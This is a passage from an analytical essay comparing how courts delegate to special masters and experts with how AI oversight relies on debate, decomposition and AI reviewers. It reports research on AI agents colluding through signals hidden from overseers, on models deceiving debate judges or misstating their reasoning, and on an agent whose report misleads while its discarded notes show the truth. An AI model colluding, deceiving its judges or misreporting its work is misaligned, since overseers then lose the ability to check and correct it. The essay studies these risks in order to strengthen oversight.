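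Dividing a task more finely doesn't reliably help, because someone still has to combine the answers. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on working out value-added tax, compared several ways of dividing the job among AI agents. With no division, 49 runs failed, and in 30 of them the first error was about which jurisdiction's rules applied. With the finest division, 46 runs failed, and in 39 of them the first error came at the last step, where an agent had to reconcile the others' answers. Two intermediate divisions did best, with 34 failures each.

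A judge who combines findings can go back to the evidence or return a report to the master with questions. This is slow and expensive, which is probably one reason courts rarely split a question more than twice. Judge Pointer gave his question to a panel, whose four members each took one scientific field, and the splitting more or less stopped there. Creating another copy of an AI model is cheap, so cost puts much less of a limit on how many times an AI task can be split.

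### How the errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten findings that must all be right, each finding is 95% reliable, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them in real courts.

Suppose the opposing parties can also challenge the findings. If five of every 100 findings are wrong, the parties flag four of those errors (80%), and the judge corrects three of the four, two errors remain. Each finding is then 98% reliable, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 82%.

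The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reliability of each finding | Chance of a sound conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 95% | 60% |
| Parties flag 80% of errors, and the judge corrects three quarters of those | 98% | 82% |
| The same, but the opponent shares half the blind spots and flags only 40% of errors | 96.5% | 70% |
| The same as the second row, but the parties also object to 20% of the correct findings, and the judge wrongly changes a quarter of those | 93.25% | 50% |
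| The same as the second row, but one split in ten omits a question that would change the result | 98% | 74% |

The fourth row is worse than having no review, because the judge fixes three errors in every 100 findings but creates almost five new ones. With these inputs, review does more harm than good once the judge accepts more than about 16% of the mistaken objections. Making it easy to object therefore helps only if the judge can recognise bad objections.

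In the last row, the conclusion would be sound only 90% of the time even if every finding were perfect, so better answers can't solve the problem.

Correlated errors sometimes help. Suppose each of ten findings has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If a single hidden fault causes all the errors, so that the findings are either all right or all wrong, that chance rises to 95%. Correlated errors do harm when people rely on one answer to check another. Suppose three reviewers vote on a finding and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

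Depth makes the problem much bigger. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for a task that splits into b parts at each level:

r(d) = ρ × r(d − 1)^b

Here r(d) is the chance that the answer is right after d levels of splitting, r(0) is the reliability of the smallest answers, and ρ is the chance of combining correct answers correctly. If each level splits a question into ten parts, the smallest answers are 98% reliable, and combining is perfect, then one level gives the 82% above. With two levels and 100 small answers, the chance that the final answer is right falls to 13%. With three levels and 1,000 small answers, it is about two in a billion.

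Checking the intermediate answers makes a large difference. If reviewers also fix 60% of the wrong answers each time a group is combined, the three figures become 93%, 79% and 64%. That assumption is generous, because an error may be much harder to spot in an answer that summarises 100 smaller ones than in a small answer. According to *Odds Law*, recursion can stay reliable at any depth only if every level has a check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The error rate allowed for each answer is the overall allowed rate divided by the number of answers. A three-level tree like this one contains 1,111 answers, counting the final one, so an overall error rate of 1% would allow each answer to be wrong only about once in 111,000 attempts.

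*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a long task without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible steps, correcting errors at each step and throwing away outputs whose form suggested a mistake. But the method needs steps small enough to check one by one, and safety research may not divide into such steps.

The formula also assumes that every answer matters, but in many disputes only some do. Judge Dyk could ignore the doubtful parts of the infringement analysis in *TechSearch* because each claim failed for another reason. Someone designing a deep split should probably look for conclusions that would still hold if some of the answers were wrong.

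### A weaker judge and a motivated opponent

The best reason to compare the two fields is that both put a less knowledgeable reviewer in charge and rely on opponents to point out errors. If opponents help a judge who can't check a chemist's testimony, they might also help a person who can't check an AI system's work.

Michael and colleagues tested this with people in all the roles. The judge had to answer a question about a science fiction story without reading the story. In a debate, two people who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. In a *consultancy*, the judge heard from only one reader, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

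A consultancy resembles private advice from a technical adviser because nobody else is there to object. Just over half of the judges' mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. But a court's adviser normally tries to help, whereas half of these consultants had instructions to mislead. The ten-point gap therefore probably exaggerates how much an opponent would improve on a neutral adviser.

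Trial lawyers would also recognize the errors in the debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In court, a judge who lets the parties comment on a draft ruling avoids this second problem.

Experiments with AI debaters and AI judges are less encouraging. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after a debate, while hearing a single expert made no clear difference (51.25% before and 48.75% after). Weaker AI judges did not improve. Developers would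 need AI judges for most debates in a large training run because people can't judge them all.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests a possible explanation, which is that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow a good argument and change their mind reaches answers they could not have found alone, while the debaters learn to exploit a judge who can't. There may be a threshold of ability below which debate makes the judge's answers worse. The paper presents this as an intuition that could be wrong, but the fourth row of the error table shows how it could happen. A judge who can't tell good objections from bad ones loses correct findings faster than they gain them.

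### What courts have that AI oversight lacks

A special master has legal duties, including disclosing conflicts of interest, and risks their reputation and career by lying. An AI model has no career to lose, but its developers can train it to answer honestly and penalise it when they catch it misleading them. *Kensington* and the Cabrera report show that people can ignore their legal duties for years, so how well those duties work depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered.

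Training creates a more serious difference. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may make mistakes that are unlike people's and that human reviewers don't expect. In one of their examples, an AI doing research tests whether another model is scheming but names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. A master usually makes mistakes that another lawyer could imagine making. Masters face some pressure to please judges, who reappoint the ones they like, but they haven't been trained the way an AI system can be, by having thousands of reports graded and their thinking adjusted after each one to win more approval.

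Parties in a lawsuit also have money at stake and can hire experts from different universities with different training. Using the same AI model on both sides of a debate corrects one fault of adversarial trials, unequal skill, but it may give the debaters the same blind spots. Shared blind spots would weaken the main safeguard of adversarial trials.

The evidence that models share errors is fairly strong:

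- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and for models that came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.
- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. People may therefore rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers become less independent.
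- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, and of 0.41 between a model's errors and people's.

The third result is less dramatic than it sounds. If three forecasters all say 50% and the event happens, all three make the same error, even if they never shared a source. The human range also came from other research. The comparison by Shi and colleagues is more useful because people and models answered the same questions. It suggests that a human reviewer adds something a second model doesn't, even when the two are about equally accurate.

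Court experts are not fully independent either, as Pointer's panel showed. But a litigant who suspects the experts share an assumption can look for one who disagrees, whereas someone who doesn't trust an AI model may find only other models with much the same training.

AI systems might also cooperate when they are supposed to be opponents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal checks on AI agents, cites research in which agents colluded through signals hidden from their overseer. The paper suggests that each side in a transaction run its own checks, outside the organisation that deploys the agent. Courts faced a human version of this problem in the consultants' misleading criticisms of Cabrera's report.

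Finally, a losing party can appeal. Appeals are slow and don't always find the truth, but they let someone else correct the decision, and the harm from most mistakes stays within one dispute. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science also corrects itself through repeated attempts, but they fear this won't work when a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous AI system, because the harm could come before anyone finds the error.

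*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses part of this problem by outlining what a developer would have to show about a system that does AI research inside a company. Since debate may not remove every error, the developer would have to show, among other things, that the system could not cause unacceptable outcomes at a given error rate. An error rate of one in 1,000 might be fine for summaries that people can redo. At the same rate, a system that takes a million actions would make about 1,000 mistakes, and one of them might be impossible to undo.

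AI oversight has some advantages over courts. Developers can ask the same question many times and keep a complete log. They can also save a copy of a debater partway through an argument and later question that copy, which has no access to anything said after it was saved. No court can do this with a witness. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, included cross-examination among its ideas for getting correct answers from experts whom the evaluator can't match.

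### Which lessons carry over

**Visible reasons.** In *Renaud*, the expert's explanation was simple enough for the judge to check. An AI system's reasons are similarly useful because they give an opponent specific claims to test, but they are weaker evidence of how the system reached its answer. Michael and colleagues note that language models can give misleading explanations of their own reasoning. Cabrera's report had the same weakness, since its reasoning did not reveal who really wrote it.

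A court checks for conflicts of interest by asking whether an expert has worked for one of the parties. The closest equivalent for an AI reviewer is to ask whether it shares a developer, base model, training data or reward model with the system it is reviewing. Any of these could give both systems the same fault, even if neither has a motive to deceive. As in *Kensington*, one check at the start would probably not be enough, especially because developers update AI models often.

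The order from the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) lets Google see only the material the technical committee relied on, so that outside companies keep sending information. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI system's own notes and search results, so overseers can usually insist on seeing everything the system considered.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* describes an agent that notices that automated accounts do most of the work in a software tool but passes on only the number of people logging in, so the tool looks almost unused. Everything in the final comparison could be accurate, and only the agent's discarded notes would show the mistake. Nobody could read all the notes from a large task, so an opponent would have to search them.

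The 1993 study of judges could not show how often they followed experts who were wrong, but AI researchers can measure this by using questions whose answers they know. Shi and colleagues tested a method that showed people three possible answers from a model, with reasons, in random order. When the model's own answer was right, people's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with this help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. The groups may have differed in other ways, but a single agreement rate would not have shown this pattern.

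Courts could also borrow from AI oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that judges who review government decisions made with AI should ask whether the agency put its system through a rigorous technical audit, rather than try to assess the algorithms themselves. That question is closer to the ones judges already handle well, but it makes the auditor another delegate, who may have conflicts of interest or leave out an important test.

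The 80% figure for the parties' ability to flag errors in the calculation above was an assumption, and courts have no good way to measure the real figure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment to measure it for AI oversight. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The result might be too optimistic, since planted errors could be easier to find than errors nobody knows about.
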